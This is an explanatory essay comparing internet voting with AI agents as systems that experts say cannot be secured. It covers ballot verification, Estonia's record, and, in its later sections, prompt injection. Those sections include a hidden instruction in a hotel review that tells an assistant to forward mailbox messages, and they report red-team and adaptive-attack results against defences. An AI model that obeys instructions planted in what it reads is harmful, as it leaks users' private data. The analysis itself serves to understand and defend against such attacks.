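# Why systems that experts call unsecurable get deployed: internet voting and AI agents

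## Internet voting and AI agents: what they are and how widely they are used

Internet voting means returning a marked ballot over the internet, through a web portal, an app or email. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it browse the web, send messages, run code or buy things for a user. The two have little in common technically, but experts have given much the same advice about both. Computer scientists have said for more than twenty years that no known technology can make internet voting secure. Security bodies and some of the companies that build agents say that prompt injection (text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions) has no full fix. Even so, Estonia, dozens of US states, several Swiss cantons and more than 200 municipalities in Ontario, Canada, offer internet voting, and companies now sell agents to the general public.

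### The path of a ballot

Many towns in Ontario have given up paper ballots altogether. *Credential Attacks in Ontario's Online Elections* (Klassen, Brunet and colleagues, 2025) describes how online voting worked in the province's 2022 municipal elections. The Municipal Property Assessment Corporation, a public body that values property for taxation, compiled the preliminary voter lists. Voters then received a letter by mail with the address of the voting site and a PIN, typically 8 to 16 digits. To log in, they entered the PIN and, in all but two of the municipalities whose rule the researchers could establish, some part of their date of birth. In 22 municipalities, that part was only the year. In Burlington, a city near Toronto, voters also receive a second code by email before they can vote, according to Global News.

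Election offices don't control the post that carries voters' PINs. Turnout across Ontario averaged 36.3% in 2022, and Klassen and colleagues infer that more than a million PINs went unused in the places without paper ballots. An election official had told them of unopened letters in the recycling bins beside a community mailbox. Voter lists also contain errors. CTV News reported in *North Bay online voting begins amid voter card concerns* (2026) that some residents received voter cards for strangers and for dead people when North Bay held its first fully online election in October 2026.

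After the login, the voter's own phone or computer shows the candidates, takes the voter's choice and encrypts it. The device's behaviour depends on the voter, the companies that wrote the operating system and browser, and anyone who has managed to put malicious software on it. The municipal clerk, who is responsible for the election, has no way to inspect the device.

The encrypted vote then crosses the networks of one or more internet providers and arrives at a server that a private company runs for the municipality. Six companies provided this service in Ontario in 2022. Two of them, Scytl and Dominion, ran the portals for just over half of the 3.8 million people who could vote online, while Intelivote had the most municipal clients, 96, mostly small ones. Each council chooses its own supplier, but neighbouring municipalities often choose the same one. Matthews (2025) reported that seven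 of the eight municipalities in Dufferin County had signed with Intelivote for the 2026 election. Neither the federal nor the provincial government tracked which company supplied which municipality, so Klassen and colleagues had to work it out from the portals' web addresses, council minutes, staff reports and YouTube videos. Canada has had a national standard for municipal online voting since December 2024, but compliance is voluntary (Brock University, *How public input on Canada’s online voting standard can impact future elections*, 2026).

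When voting closes, the system separates the votes from the voters' names, then decrypts the votes and adds them up. This process is fast. In midwestern Ontario in October 2026, online and telephone voting ended at 8 p.m. and the first results were expected after 8:30, according to CKNX News Today's *Just hours left to vote in the 2026 municipal election* (2026). The process can also fail. In March 2026 the Swiss canton of Basel-Stadt could not decrypt its electronic ballot box after a federal vote, according to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Media releases*.

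In the United States, election offices often transfer ballots returned over the internet to paper. A soldier abroad may email a marked ballot as an attachment or upload it to a portal, and the local election office then prints it or copies the choices onto a card that its scanners can read. The paper records what reached the office, and the voter never sees it.

Cities that use internet voting argue that this chain is safe. The City of Oshawa's *Internet Voting*, a page of myths and facts for residents, cites encryption, authentication controls and independent testing. It assures voters that the system encrypts each vote instantly and that nobody can trace it back to them. Encryption does protect a vote in transit and, with sound procedures, can protect it on the server, but it doesn't help if the phone changes the voter's choice before encrypting it.

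### Secrecy and evidence

An election needs a secret ballot because anyone who can check how a person voted can pay for that vote or punish it. An employer, party worker or husband who can't check has only the voter's word. An election also needs evidence that the result is correct, mainly for the losing side, since the winner's supporters rarely ask how the votes were counted. If the losers have no good reason to believe the result, the election has not settled the question it was held to decide.

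The two requirements are hard to meet together. The simplest evidence would be a public list of who voted for whom, which anyone could check, but it would end secrecy. Paper voting at a polling place meets both requirements by physical means. An official checks the voter's name and hands over a ballot with no name on it, and the voter marks it alone and puts it in a box in view of observers. After that, nobody can connect the ballot to the voter, but it can still be recounted.

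In internet voting, the voter's identity and choice pass through the same device to the same server, and software has to separate them where no observer can watch. Verified Voting, a US group that campaigns against internet voting, says on its page *Internet Voting* that it is impossible with current technology to both check voters' identities and keep their votes private.

This matters more in close elections, and local elections are often very close. In Ontario municipalities without paper ballots, Klassen and colleagues counted 24 races in 2022 decided by ten votes or fewer and another 148 decided by 11 to 100. A candidate who loses by six votes in such a town can ask for a recount, but the recount can only use the disputed record on the company's server.

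### Where people vote online

US election law puts internet voting together with fax under the name "electronic ballot return". The count for January 2026, in the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Vermont*, a fact sheet that sets one state's rules beside the national picture, is 32 states and Washington, D.C. for military and overseas voters. Thirteen states and D.C. allow it for voters with disabilities. (Vermont allows it for nobody.)

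These figures include states, such as California and Florida, that accepted faxed ballots but not emailed ones in 2024, according to Verified Voting's state-by-state list. They are also a poor guide to the number of ballots, because nearly everywhere only particular groups qualify. Eligibility has expanded in some states. West Virginia opened a web portal in 24 counties in 2018 and statewide in 2020. Its list of eligible voters includes military and overseas voters, voters with physical disabilities, and first responders on duty away from home. Nevada includes tribal members who live on a reservation, and Texas has a provision for people on space flights.

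In Ontario, by contrast, a municipality that adopts online voting usually offers it to everyone on its voter list. In 2022, 219 municipalities with 3.8 million eligible voters did so, up from 177 municipalities with 2.7 million in 2018. That was over half of the 417 that held elections, and more than 150 of the 219 had no paper ballot, only internet or telephone voting. Nicole Goodman, a Brock University political scientist who co-wrote the Ontario study, elsewhere gives the 2022 figure as 222, and Brock University quotes her as expecting record use in the October 2026 elections. The Canadian Press (2026) put the number of Ontario municipalities holding elections that year at 414. New adopters besides North Bay include St. Clair Township, which voted by post in 2022 and has switched to online ballots only, according to Sarnia News Today's *Online voting aims to increase turnout in St. Clair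 Township* (2026). Oshawa was more cautious, approving internet voting for the advance period and keeping paper available on voting day.

Estonia has gone furthest of any country with internet voting. It has offered it to the whole electorate since 2005, and slightly more than half of the votes in the 2023 parliamentary election were cast online. Switzerland uses it much less, and its government still calls it a trial. Four cantons, Basel-Stadt, St Gallen, Graubünden and Thurgau, hold federal licences until June 2027 to offer it to a limited part of the electorate. After the failure in Basel-Stadt, the Swiss Federal Chancellery judged a repetition very unlikely and authorised the other three cantons to use internet voting in the next federal vote, in June 2026.

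### The path of an agent's task

Now suppose that a user asks an agent to find the invitation to a conference in her email and to book a train and a hotel to match. In outline, this happens:

1. The company's software gives the model one long text, made up of the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and a description of the tools available.
2. The model produces a command to search the mailbox. The software runs the search and adds the messages it finds to the text.
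3. From the invitation the model extracts the place and the dates, and it produces further commands to look up trains and hotels. The software fetches the web pages and adds those too.
4. The model fills in the booking forms, perhaps after signing in to a site with the user's stored password, and the user approves the payment.
5. The agent emails the organisers to say when she will arrive.

At step 1, all the words come from the user or the company whose product she has chosen, but from step 2 onwards most of them come from strangers. Anybody who has her email address can write to her. The hotel's owner wrote its description, previous guests wrote the reviews, and advertisers wrote some of the rest. All this text enters the model as more words in the sequence, just as her request did.

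That makes prompt injection possible. One of the hotel reviews might end with a sentence, perhaps in white letters on a white background, telling any AI assistant to forward the latest messages in the mailbox to a certain address. If the model treats the sentence as part of its task, the agent sends the messages. This is indirect prompt injection. The attacker needs no access to the user's account or the company's computers, only a way to leave text in a page, email or file that the model will read. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions to the model himself, as when a customer gets a shop's chatbot to ignore the shop's rules. Indirect injection is the greater worry for agents, since the victim is a user who has done nothing unusual.

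Control over an AI agent is divided, much as it is in internet voting. The user decides what to ask and which accounts to connect, and the company controls the model and the software around it. Neither controls what is in the inbox or on the web pages the agent reads, but the agent has to read text from strangers to do its task.

OpenAI's consumer agents, called Dots, can browse, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts the user has connected (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). According to *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026), they can also sign in to websites with passwords from a password manager, and purchases through ChatGPT's Wallet feature require the user's approval. Approval is a real safeguard, because an attacker who has hijacked an agent gains little from a purchase that the user reads and refuses. But it comes late in the task, after text written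 by strangers has already influenced, for example, which hotel the user is looking at, and an agent with access to a mailbox could do harm without spending money. The amount of outside text is also likely to grow, since Dots will soon have their own email addresses so that people can copy them in on conversations (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*).

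### How far agents have spread

OpenAI launched its Dots agents in September 2026 for subscribers to its Pro plan, which starts at $100 a month. On 2 December it opened them to the $20 Plus plan and extended them to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's announcement of the expansion, says that they are on by default in the version of ChatGPT for large organisations. It suggests using them for household tasks, such as noticing that an internet bill has gone up and looking for a better deal, or watching several websites for an apartment. Some of these tasks run for weeks without a new request, so the agent may read text written by strangers while the user is away.

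Dots have rivals in Meta's Muse, an assistant that Forlini calls popular, and in a similar product from a startup called Instinct.

Coding agents and browser agents were in use before these. Coding agents, such as OpenAI's Codex, which Forlini dates to May 2025, write and run programs for a developer, and they read documentation, bug reports and software packages that other people wrote. Browser agents, such as Perplexity's Comet, click through websites for the user, so nearly everything they read comes from other people.

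The two cases differ in who makes the choice. In an Ontario town without paper ballots, the council has decided for every voter, and a resident who distrusts the system can only abstain. Nobody has to subscribe to Dots, but an agent reads the messages other people send to a subscriber, whether or not those people want it to. In both cases, someone with the authority to refuse has adopted a system that specialists say they do not know how to secure. Why does that happen, and can we learn anything from the longer history of internet voting about what to expect from agents?

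## Why computer scientists say internet voting cannot be secured

In January 2026, 21 computer scientists signed *Internet voting is insecure and should not be used in public elections*, a statement on the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy. They say that no known or foreseeable technology can make internet voting secure. This claim is stronger, at least in its wording, than the US National Academies' 2018 recommendation. That recommendation, as quoted in Verified Voting's *Internet Voting FAQ*, begins with "At the present time", which leaves open the possibility that a later product could be secure.

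A system is "unsecurable" when no known or foreseeable design provides a required guarantee while keeping the function people want it for. A public election requires two guarantees. If software or a person changes votes, someone must be able to detect it and officials must be able to correct the result. It must also be impossible for anyone, including the voter, to prove how she voted. The function people want from internet voting is the ability to vote from their own phone or computer without handling paper.

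Votes would be much easier to secure if they didn't have to be secret, because a public list of who voted for whom would expose any altered vote. They would also be much easier to secure if people downloaded a blank ballot, marked it on paper and mailed it. The paper ballots would be evidence of the votes, but people would no longer be voting over the internet.

The claim is a judgement about existing and foreseeable designs, not a proof that secure internet voting is impossible, and it could turn out wrong. The signers think research on future systems is worth doing and allow that one may some day survive scrutiny.

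Three weaker descriptions are often confused with this one. A system is insecure as built when it has a flaw that somebody knows how to fix. CITP Blog's *An Algorithmic Failure Beneath the Secret Ballot* (2026) describes such a flaw in ballot scanners used at Georgia polling places. The scanners shuffle their electronic records so that nobody can match a record to a voter, but the flaw, public since 2022, makes the shuffle reversible. Max Springer, who is not a security researcher, used AI tools and public records to recover the order of 1.5 million ballots from the state's May 2026 primary, 98.9% of those cast in person, in a few hours. Anyone who also knows when a person voted can then find that person's ballot. The failure is serious, but a software update fixes it, and some states have not installed the update.

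Some developers of internet voting consider it not yet secured, meaning that a credible design exists but nobody has finished building or testing it.

Finally, a system can be risky but acceptable. The University of Tartu's *Election technology is neither good nor bad. It’s disinformation that creates confusion* reports a lecture in which the cybersecurity expert Liisa Past argued that no election system is fully secure, and that a democracy should aim to make attackers spend more on a breach than they could gain from it. Most security works this way, but applying it to an election requires estimating what the result is worth to a hostile government. Past also noted that politically motivated attackers mainly want to discredit elections. They gain from a breach even if the winner stays the same.

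### The argument and the best replies to it

The technical case rests on five premises:

1. Malicious software may be running on the voter's phone or computer.
2. Outsiders or insiders may get into the servers that receive the votes, or into the election office's own computers.
3. Because the ballot is secret, nobody can go back afterwards and match recorded votes to voters.
4. The voter has made no paper record that officials could count instead.
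5. One attacker, anywhere in the world, can change many votes at once.

Hardly anyone disputes that voters' devices can be hacked. An earlier CITP Blog post, written while Colorado's legislature was considering internet voting, reported about 25 serious new vulnerabilities a year in Apple's phone software between 2018 and 2020, and 103 a year in Android. Malware that exploits one of these vulnerabilities can show the voter a ballot for Smith but send a ballot for Jones.

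The best reply is to keep the voter's choice hidden from her phone. In a method called code voting, the election office mails each voter a sheet with a different random code beside each candidate's name, and she types in the code for her choice. Because the phone has no record of which code belongs to which candidate, it can block or garble her vote but can't switch it to another candidate. But anyone who sees both the sheets and the incoming codes can read the votes, a voter can sell her sheet, and a long American ballot would require typing dozens of codes. The basic version also gives the voter no way to check that her code arrived. And the method depends on postal mail, which many overseas voters want to avoid.

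Cryptographers have a much better defense for servers. The system can publish the encrypted votes, and several trustees, each holding only part of the decryption key, can shuffle and decrypt them while producing mathematical evidence that no vote was changed. Anyone can check this evidence with their own software. An intruder on the server could still stop the election but couldn't alter the votes the server had received without being detected. Printing the ballots at the election office doesn't provide this protection. As the campaign group Free Speech For People (2026) points out, an attacker can change a vote before it reaches the printer.

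Defenders reply that societies already compromise on secrecy. Eldridge (2018), in *A Trustworthy Electronic Voting System for Australian Federal Elections*, accepts that postal voting gives up guaranteed privacy, and some protection against tampering, in exchange for access. A husband can watch his wife fill in a postal ballot as easily as he can watch her vote on a phone, so coercion at home is an argument against all remote voting, not just internet voting. Vote-buying is different, because a buyer has to deal with postal voters one at a time, while software could collect proof of how thousands of people voted and pay them automatically. None of this restores the link between names and votes, which is what the premise is about.

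One response to internet voting's lack of a paper record is to add one. MERGE, a protocol that the US defence research agency DARPA funded, does this for soldiers abroad. The soldier votes at a kiosk on the base. The kiosk sends an encrypted vote home over the internet and prints a paper ballot, which the soldier checks and posts. The post takes about five days, so officials count the electronic vote straight away. Later they examine a random sample of all the paper ballots in the election, and if the sample casts doubt on the winner, they count all the paper ballots. If a soldier's paper ballot never arrives, the audit treats it as a vote for every losing candidate, so missing ballots can only make a full count more likely.

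Appel and Stark (2024), in *An Internet Voting System Fatally Flawed in Creative New Ways*, found interesting ideas in MERGE but no American jurisdiction that could use it. Only 5% of US voters live in states with binding audits of this kind, and those states audit only some contests. A hacked kiosk could also print the wrong address on the envelopes of soldiers whose votes the hacker disliked. Appel and Stark would keep the kiosk, which helps soldiers who have no printer, and drop the electronic vote. That seems right, because if the paper ballot has to settle any disagreement, the internet vote adds little beyond an earlier provisional result. Vanessa Teague, the cryptographer who led MERGE's design, is among the 21 signers of the 2026 statement.

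The remaining problem is the scale of a possible attack. Andrew Appel, the Princeton computer scientist who wrote the MERGE critique with Philip Stark, argued in CITP Blog's *Mobile Voting Project’s vote-by-smartphone has real security gaps* that one person can hack an online election invisibly and at a huge scale. He was answering Bradley Tusk, an investor who campaigns for voting by phone. Tusk had told NPR in December 2025 that polling places and postal ballots go wrong all the time, such as when volunteers don't turn up, somebody pulls the fire alarm or a truck loses ballots. Appel agreed that such failures happen, but wrote that officials can usually see them, measure them and recover from them.

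A defender could answer better than Tusk did by noting that internet voting is decentralized. Ontario's municipalities use several companies, so no single break-in would reach all of them. But one company can serve dozens of towns, and an attacker needs to change only a handful of votes to swing a close race. The Georgia case also shows that one person can do mass damage to polling-place voting remotely, although Springer could only read votes there, not change them.

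Each of these replies works to some extent on its own, but it is much harder to build one system that combines them all, keeps votes secret and still lets people vote by phone. The most serious attempt is end-to-end verifiable voting, a class of cryptographic protocols that let voters check that their vote was recorded and counted as cast.

### How a voter checks an encrypted ballot

*Publicly Understandable Electronic Voting* (2026) divides the checking into three parts. The encrypted ballot must contain the voter's choice (cast as intended), the public record must contain that same ballot (recorded as cast), and the count must include every recorded ballot correctly (tallied as recorded). A system that achieves all three is "software independent", which means that an undetected fault in its software cannot cause an undetectable change in the result. Software independence doesn't guarantee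 that anyone can repair the result after detecting a change.

The hard part is casting as intended, because the voter can't read an encrypted ballot. Many protocols use a method named after the cryptographer Josh Benaloh, in which the voter tests ballots and then throws them away:

1. The voter picks Smith. Her phone draws a random number *r* and encrypts her choice with it, producing the ballot *b* = Enc(Smith, *r*). The same choice and the same number always produce the same *b*, but nobody without *r* or the election's secret key can work back from *b* to Smith.
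2. The phone displays a short code computed from *b*. It can't change *b* after this without changing the code.
3. Only now does she say whether she wants to check this ballot or cast it.
4. If she checks, the phone reveals *r*. She uses a second device to encrypt Smith with *r* and compares the codes. If the phone had encrypted Jones, they differ. Either way she discards the ballot and starts again, with a new random number.
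5. If she casts, the phone sends *b* and keeps *r* to itself. She can later look for her code on the public list.
6. After voting closes, the trustees shuffle and decrypt the ballots and publish their evidence.

She has to discard the ballot she checked because *r* is a receipt. Anyone who has it can repeat the calculation and see that she voted for Smith, so a vote-buyer would ask for it. The protocol is receipt-free (voters cannot prove how they voted) only if *r* stays hidden for every ballot that counts, so she never checks the vote she casts. She trusts that vote because the phone had to commit to the ballot before she chose whether to check it or cast it. If she checks one ballot in four, at random, a phone that always cheats has a one in four chance of being caught on each ballot.

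This way of testing ballots is clever, but few voters would guess why it works, and the 21 signers call it highly counterintuitive. A voter might conclude that the ballot she tested was fine but that she can't know whether the one she sent was.

Other designs let her check the real vote. In Selene, a protocol described in *Intelligo ut Confido* (Zollinger, Rønne and colleagues, 2024), each voter receives a tracking number that points to her vote, in plain text, in the published results. If a vote-buyer asks for the number, she can give him a false one that points to a vote for his candidate, and he can't tell the difference. This is probably the best answer yet to the problem of receipts. But *Intelligo ut Confido* stresses that such a mechanism protects voters only if they understand it and use it, and researchers have rarely tested one with ordinary users. A voter who learns that tracking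 numbers can be false might reasonably doubt that her own is real.

The check also needs a second device, since malware that controls both the voting app and the checking app can make them agree. Few voters are likely to do this. The usual evidence comes from polling places where a touchscreen machine prints the ballot. Appel and Stark recount that when researchers changed one contest on the printout, only 7% of voters reported it, though they only had to read the paper in their hands. The figure doesn't directly measure online checking, but a longer procedure on two devices seems unlikely to attract more people.

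### Five hundred altered votes

Suppose that malware alters 500 votes and that a random 2% of voters check their votes. On average, ten of the affected voters would notice. The chance that none of them checks is 0.98^500, or about 0.004%, so the chance that at least one notices is about 99.996%.

If 2% of voters check their votes, the cryptography will almost certainly reveal an attack of this size. But it is unclear what officials should do with ten complaints.

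The voters can't prove them. A check on a second device can show that the phone encrypted Jones, but it can't show that the voter had touched Smith. Someone who touched Jones by mistake, or on purpose, and now insists on Smith would produce exactly the same evidence. The only record of what she meant to do is in her head. (Disputes about recording are easier. If the server digitally signs her ballot's code and the ballot then vanishes from the public list, the signature is proof, provided that her device showed her a real one.)

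Officials could let the ten vote again, which leaves about 490 altered votes in the count. If those votes moved from Smith to Jones, they changed the margin by about 980. Officials could instead cancel the election, but if ten unproven complaints are enough to do that, any candidate who expects to lose can ask ten friends to complain falsely. Raising the threshold to a hundred complaints lets an attacker alter more votes without forcing a cancellation, and makes false complaints only slightly harder to organize. No threshold works well, because officials can't tell true complaints from false ones. The system lacks dispute resolution, a procedure by which a voter who sees a wrong vote can prove it to officials.

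In small races, fraud is unlikely to be detected. Moving six votes from the winner to the runner-up would have reversed the result in any of the Ontario races decided by ten votes or fewer. At the same 2% rate of checking, the chance that at least one of those six voters would notice is 1 − 0.98^6, or about 11%.

### VoteSecure

In November 2025 Tusk's Mobile Voting Foundation released VoteSecure, an open-source protocol and software kit for end-to-end verifiable voting, and said that secure and verifiable mobile voting was now within reach. Joe Kiniry and Daniel Zimmerman of the company Free & Fair led the 16 months of work. Both had worked on *The Future of Voting* (Dzieduszycka-Suinat, Murray and colleagues, 2015), a feasibility study of end-to-end verifiable voting. Kiniry said in the foundation's press release that he believed the kit met the standards for the highest levels of certification.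 Free & Fair's own announcement was more modest, calling it a protocol and a reference library, not a complete voting system.

Unlike the discard method, VoteSecure lets a voter use a second device to look inside her encrypted ballot and then cast that same ballot. This is far easier to understand, but it brings back the problem of receipts. The 2026 statement describes the attack. The checking app has to run on another device, probably a PC, where the voter can install her own software. That software can extract the random numbers during the check, and she can use them to prove her vote to a buyer. Thousands of voters can do the same, because the software automates the process.

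Teague and Olivier Pereira reported another flaw on 13 January 2026, one that allows a "clash attack". In this attack, a corrupt system gives the same tracking code to several voters who made the same choice. Each voter finds her code on the public list, but they are all looking at the same ballot, and the system replaces their other ballots with votes of its own.

Appel's criticisms are more fundamental than either flaw, because they would apply even to a perfect implementation. He doubts that voters will check. He also found that Free & Fair's own threat analysis marks two problems "Out of Scope": an infected phone, and what officials should do when many voters report a failed check. Tusk answered that jurisdictions have different views on handling disputes, and each could have its vendor build whatever procedure it wanted. Appel replied that there are no procedures to choose from, and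 the example of the ten complaints supports him.

Kiniry and Zimmerman told their critics that they differed "not so much in values as in assumptions about what is achievable" when people vote unsupervised. The 21 signers took this as an admission that all the criticisms were accurate. In the quoted words, Kiniry and Zimmerman concede that the goals are out of reach when people vote at home, but not that every criticism is accurate. In a later account, they compare VoteSecure to a car's engine and say a vendor still has to build the car around it. They say they have corrected three issues found by independent researchers, that no public election has used any version, and that the protection depends on voters doing the checks. The vendor still has to provide remedies and procedures for failed checks.

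They have a fair point that an open protocol outsiders can test would be better than email, which some US voters already use to return ballots with no means of checking anything. A change to the protocol can fix the flaw that allows a clash attack, so that flaw belongs under "insecure as built". VoteSecure also provides no proof in a dispute, and that problem does not belong in the same category.

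### "We bank online"

People trust their phones with their savings, which gives some support to the idea that they could trust them with a vote. Phone banking shows that ordinary devices can carry valuable transactions every day without general collapse, even though some of those devices are infected.

But banks achieve this by managing fraud rather than preventing it. As the earlier CITP Blog post explains, a bank decides how much fraud to tolerate in return for convenience, can suspend a card as soon as it suspects fraud, and can trace every transaction. Customers can check their statements and dispute payments they didn't make, under a procedure set by law. All of this depends on the bank knowing who paid whom.

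An election office, unlike a bank, must not know what each person chose. Benaloh, in a foreword that Eldridge quotes, observes that most security systems protect insiders from outsiders, while in an election "every participant" is "potentially malicious", including officials and voters. Nobody can send a voter a statement of how she voted without creating a receipt that she could use to prove her vote to others. A bank can also refund a small rate of fraud from its profits, but an election office cannot refund votes, and a fraud rate of half a percent can elect the wrong mayor. Online banking is acceptable despite its risks because losses can be detected and reversed, which ballot secrecy prevents in an election.

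### Estonia's record

The harder objection is that Estonia has used online voting since 2005 with no proven fraud, and its system has safeguards that few other places can match. *Security Analysis of the Estonian Internet Voting System* (Halderman, Hursti and colleagues, 2014) describes how those safeguards worked in the October 2013 municipal elections.

Every voter has a national identity card with a chip that can authenticate her and make legally binding digital signatures. The secret keys never leave the card, and each use requires a PIN. The voting program encrypts her choice and the card signs the encrypted vote, like a ballot in a plain inner envelope inside a signed outer one. Before the count, officials strip off the signatures and carry the anonymous encrypted votes on a DVD to a counting computer that is never connected to a network.

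The voter could vote repeatedly during the online period, with only the last vote counting, and could override it by voting in person on election day. This was a defence against coercion and vote buying, since a buyer who watched her vote couldn't know whether she would replace it later. Repeat voting also helps with errors. *Exploiting re-voting in the Helios election system* (2016) notes that a voter whose check fails can vote again until it succeeds.

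To let the voter check her vote, her computer displayed a QR code containing the random number *r* and an identifier for the vote. A phone app fetched the encrypted vote from the server, encrypted each candidate's name with *r* until one matched, and displayed that name. She could do this up to three times within 30 minutes. While the code worked, she could also use it to prove to a vote buyer how she had voted, but that proof was nearly worthless to the buyer because she was allowed to vote again.

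Four members of Halderman's team watched the 2013 election as accredited observers, and the team then rebuilt the system in a laboratory and attacked it. Their malware stole votes on the voter's computer despite the identity card and the checking app, partly by exploiting the rule that lets people vote more than once. Malware that has recorded a voter's PIN can wait until the half hour for checking the vote has passed and the card is back in the reader, then cast a new vote that replaces the checked one. The team also showed that malware on the counting computer could change votes between decryption and the count.

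Some of the problems the team saw were due to carelessness. Staff typed passwords in view of the official cameras, prepared the public's voting software on a PC with shortcuts to a gambling site, and moved the final results on somebody's personal USB stick. Better discipline would fix all of these. The team objected mainly to the design, which required trust in voters' computers, the servers and the staff where other schemes offer proof. They advised Estonia to stop using the system.

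Estonian officials rejected the report. In ERR News' *Government Calls Group's Criticism of National E-Voting System Unfair*, Priit Vinkel, the head of the electoral committee, said his staff already knew about and were addressing everything in it, and found its timing, just before the European Parliament elections, suspicious. ERR News also reported that Tallinn's city council had paid for the observers' lodging, and the city's mayor led the party that had tried to end online voting. This connection is a reason to read the report carefully, but the work later passed peer review at a leading security conference and appeared as *Security Analysis of the Estonian Internet Voting System* (Springall, Finkenauer and colleagues, 2014).

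The committee made a stronger case in its written reply, arguing that six elections had passed "without a single incident" that influenced the outcome, that the attacks were not feasible in practice, and that it had many ways to detect manipulation. The researchers answered point by point in *Our response to the National Election Committee's statement*, writing that the committee would not disclose its detection methods and could not prove that the six results were sound.

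The value of a clean record depends on how likely fraud was to be noticed. If malware had crudely switched 20,000 votes in an election with the checking app, and 2% of the affected voters had checked, about 400 people would have seen the wrong name. They couldn't have proved it, but the country would have heard about it. So the absence of incidents is evidence against large, clumsy attacks on voters' computers since 2013. It is much weaker evidence against malware that waits until the half-hour checking period ends, or against tampering on the counting computer, because the app could detect neither.

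The demand for proof can also become circular. After the 2011 election, a student, Paavo Pihelgas, showed that a virus could block votes for certain candidates without the voter's knowledge, and asked the Supreme Court to annul the online results. The court refused because nobody had shown actual manipulation or an effect on the outcome. Kitcat (2014), one of Halderman's co-authors, recalled asking committee members three years later what would make them halt online voting, and they could think of nothing.

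Estonia has since moved to a newer system, IVXV, and *A Protocol for Cast-as-Intended Verifiability with a Second Device* (2023) notes that Estonian election law sets requirements for individual checking. The specific lapses of 2013 may no longer apply. In a comment under the 2026 statement, one of its 21 signers credited Estonia with long experience of Russian cyberattacks but held that malware on voters' devices remains a threat. The signer also pointed out that the system requires everyone to have a smart identity card, which the United States doesn't have.

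## Whether prompt injection is unsecurable in the same sense

Election officials have to establish a result without seeing how anyone voted. Companies that run AI agents don't have this constraint, because they can record every page an agent reads and every command it issues, and connect all of it to a named user. Agents are instead hard to secure because of how a language model takes in text.

### One sequence of text

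A language model receives a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the whole sequence to compute a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again. This process produces both an agent's prose and its commands to its tools. No separate channel carries instructions, and any token can influence everything that comes after it.

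Developers use special markers to show the model where their standing instructions end and where the user's request or a fetched web page begins. Ordinary software can stop outsiders from forging these markers. Companies then train the model to rank its sources, so that the developer's rules outweigh the user's wishes and text from a web page has no authority. OpenAI calls this ranking the instruction hierarchy. But a marker affects the model's output only because the model has learned from examples to give it weight. It is one of many influences on the next token, and an attacker can look for wording that outweighs it.

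Training the model to ignore every instruction in fetched text wouldn't work either, because the user wants some of those instructions followed. When an agent books a user's trip to a conference, the invitation may ask guests to choose one of two hotels and to tell a Ms Novak when they will arrive. The user wants the agent to do both. If the same email also asks for the latest messages in her mailbox, that request has the same form as the others. It differs only in that she doesn't want the agent to follow it, and the model has to guess that from context.

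### The fix for databases

Web programmers faced a similar problem in the late 1990s. A site would take what a visitor typed into a search box, paste it into a command written in SQL, the usual language of databases, and send the result to the database. A visitor who typed pieces of SQL could change the command and, for example, read the whole customer table. Programmers now prevent this "SQL injection" with parameterised queries. The program sends the database a command with an empty slot, and the database interprets the command before it puts the visitor's text in the slot, so it never interprets that text as SQL.

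With a parameterised query, the database derives a plan from the trusted command alone and then applies that plan to the untrusted text. That text can affect which rows come back, but it can't turn a search into a deletion. A language model processes the command and the text together, so its choice of action depends on the text as well.

The database fix relies on two conditions that don't hold for agents. First, SQL has a strict grammar, so the database can identify exactly which characters belong to the command, whereas the same English sentence can be an order, a quotation or a line in a story. Second, the database only has to store the visitor's text or compare it with other text, but a model has to interpret an invitation to find the date in it.

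Part of the idea does carry over. A system can settle its plan before any model reads *d*, and some of the defences described below do this.

### The guarantee and the function

For an agent, the required guarantee would be that text from a stranger never causes a harmful action the user hasn't authorised, such as sending out her private data, spending her money or deleting her files. People want an agent that reads whatever it finds during the task and acts on it without asking at every step.

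How much of that guarantee a user needs depends on the task. If the agent is sorting copies of her holiday photos and is hijacked, she loses an afternoon. A shop can refund a mistaken purchase, a backup can restore a deleted file, and the company's records can usually show what happened. Banks manage fraud this way. But nobody can undo a leak of private messages, so a failure rate that is acceptable for photos may be far too high for a mailbox. In a public election, the guarantee is the same for every ballot, and no voter can choose to accept less.

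People who call prompt injection unfixable may mean that no model resists every injection, that no system containing such a model can be safe, or that no useful general agent can be safe. Evidence that attackers can fool a model directly supports only the first claim.

### Can a model resist every injection?

A model that ignored all outside text would resist every injection but be useless as an agent, so the claim that prompt injection is unsecurable has to be about models that can use what they read. Nobody has shown that every such model must be vulnerable, or knows how to prove that a particular one isn't. The evidence comes from attempted attacks, and the results depend heavily on who was attacking.

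*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model break its own safety rules. The inventors of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The study used adaptive attacks, designed with knowledge of each defence. Programs repeatedly varied the attack text, keeping whatever came closest to working, and more than 500 people competed for prize money to break the defences by hand. The attack success rate was above 90% against most of the defences, and the human competitors got past all of them. These results are strong evidence that blocking a fixed list of old attacks does little to show that a defence is secure. They are weaker evidence about the newest models, which companies have since trained against adaptive attackers.

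Whole models have held up better than those added defences, though none has resisted every attack in a large competition. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran one for the security company Gray Swan AI, together with staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and US government institutes that test AI. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, hiding instructions in material that the agents would read. Between 0.5% and 8.5% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. These rates average over skilled and unskilled attackers, so an expert would probably succeed more often.

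The best evidence on the other side comes from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks on browser agents succeeded across 129 test scenarios. In Anthropic's browser tests of its predecessor, Opus 4.8, 31.5% of attempts succeeded without extra safeguards and 0.5% with them, according to VentureBeat. If the zero holds up, it is remarkable, especially since OpenAI had said the previous December that prompt injection might never be fully solved. But zero failures in 129 independent scenarios would still be compatible with a true failure rate of about 2%. In a broader Gray Swan test, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

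### What OpenAI measured

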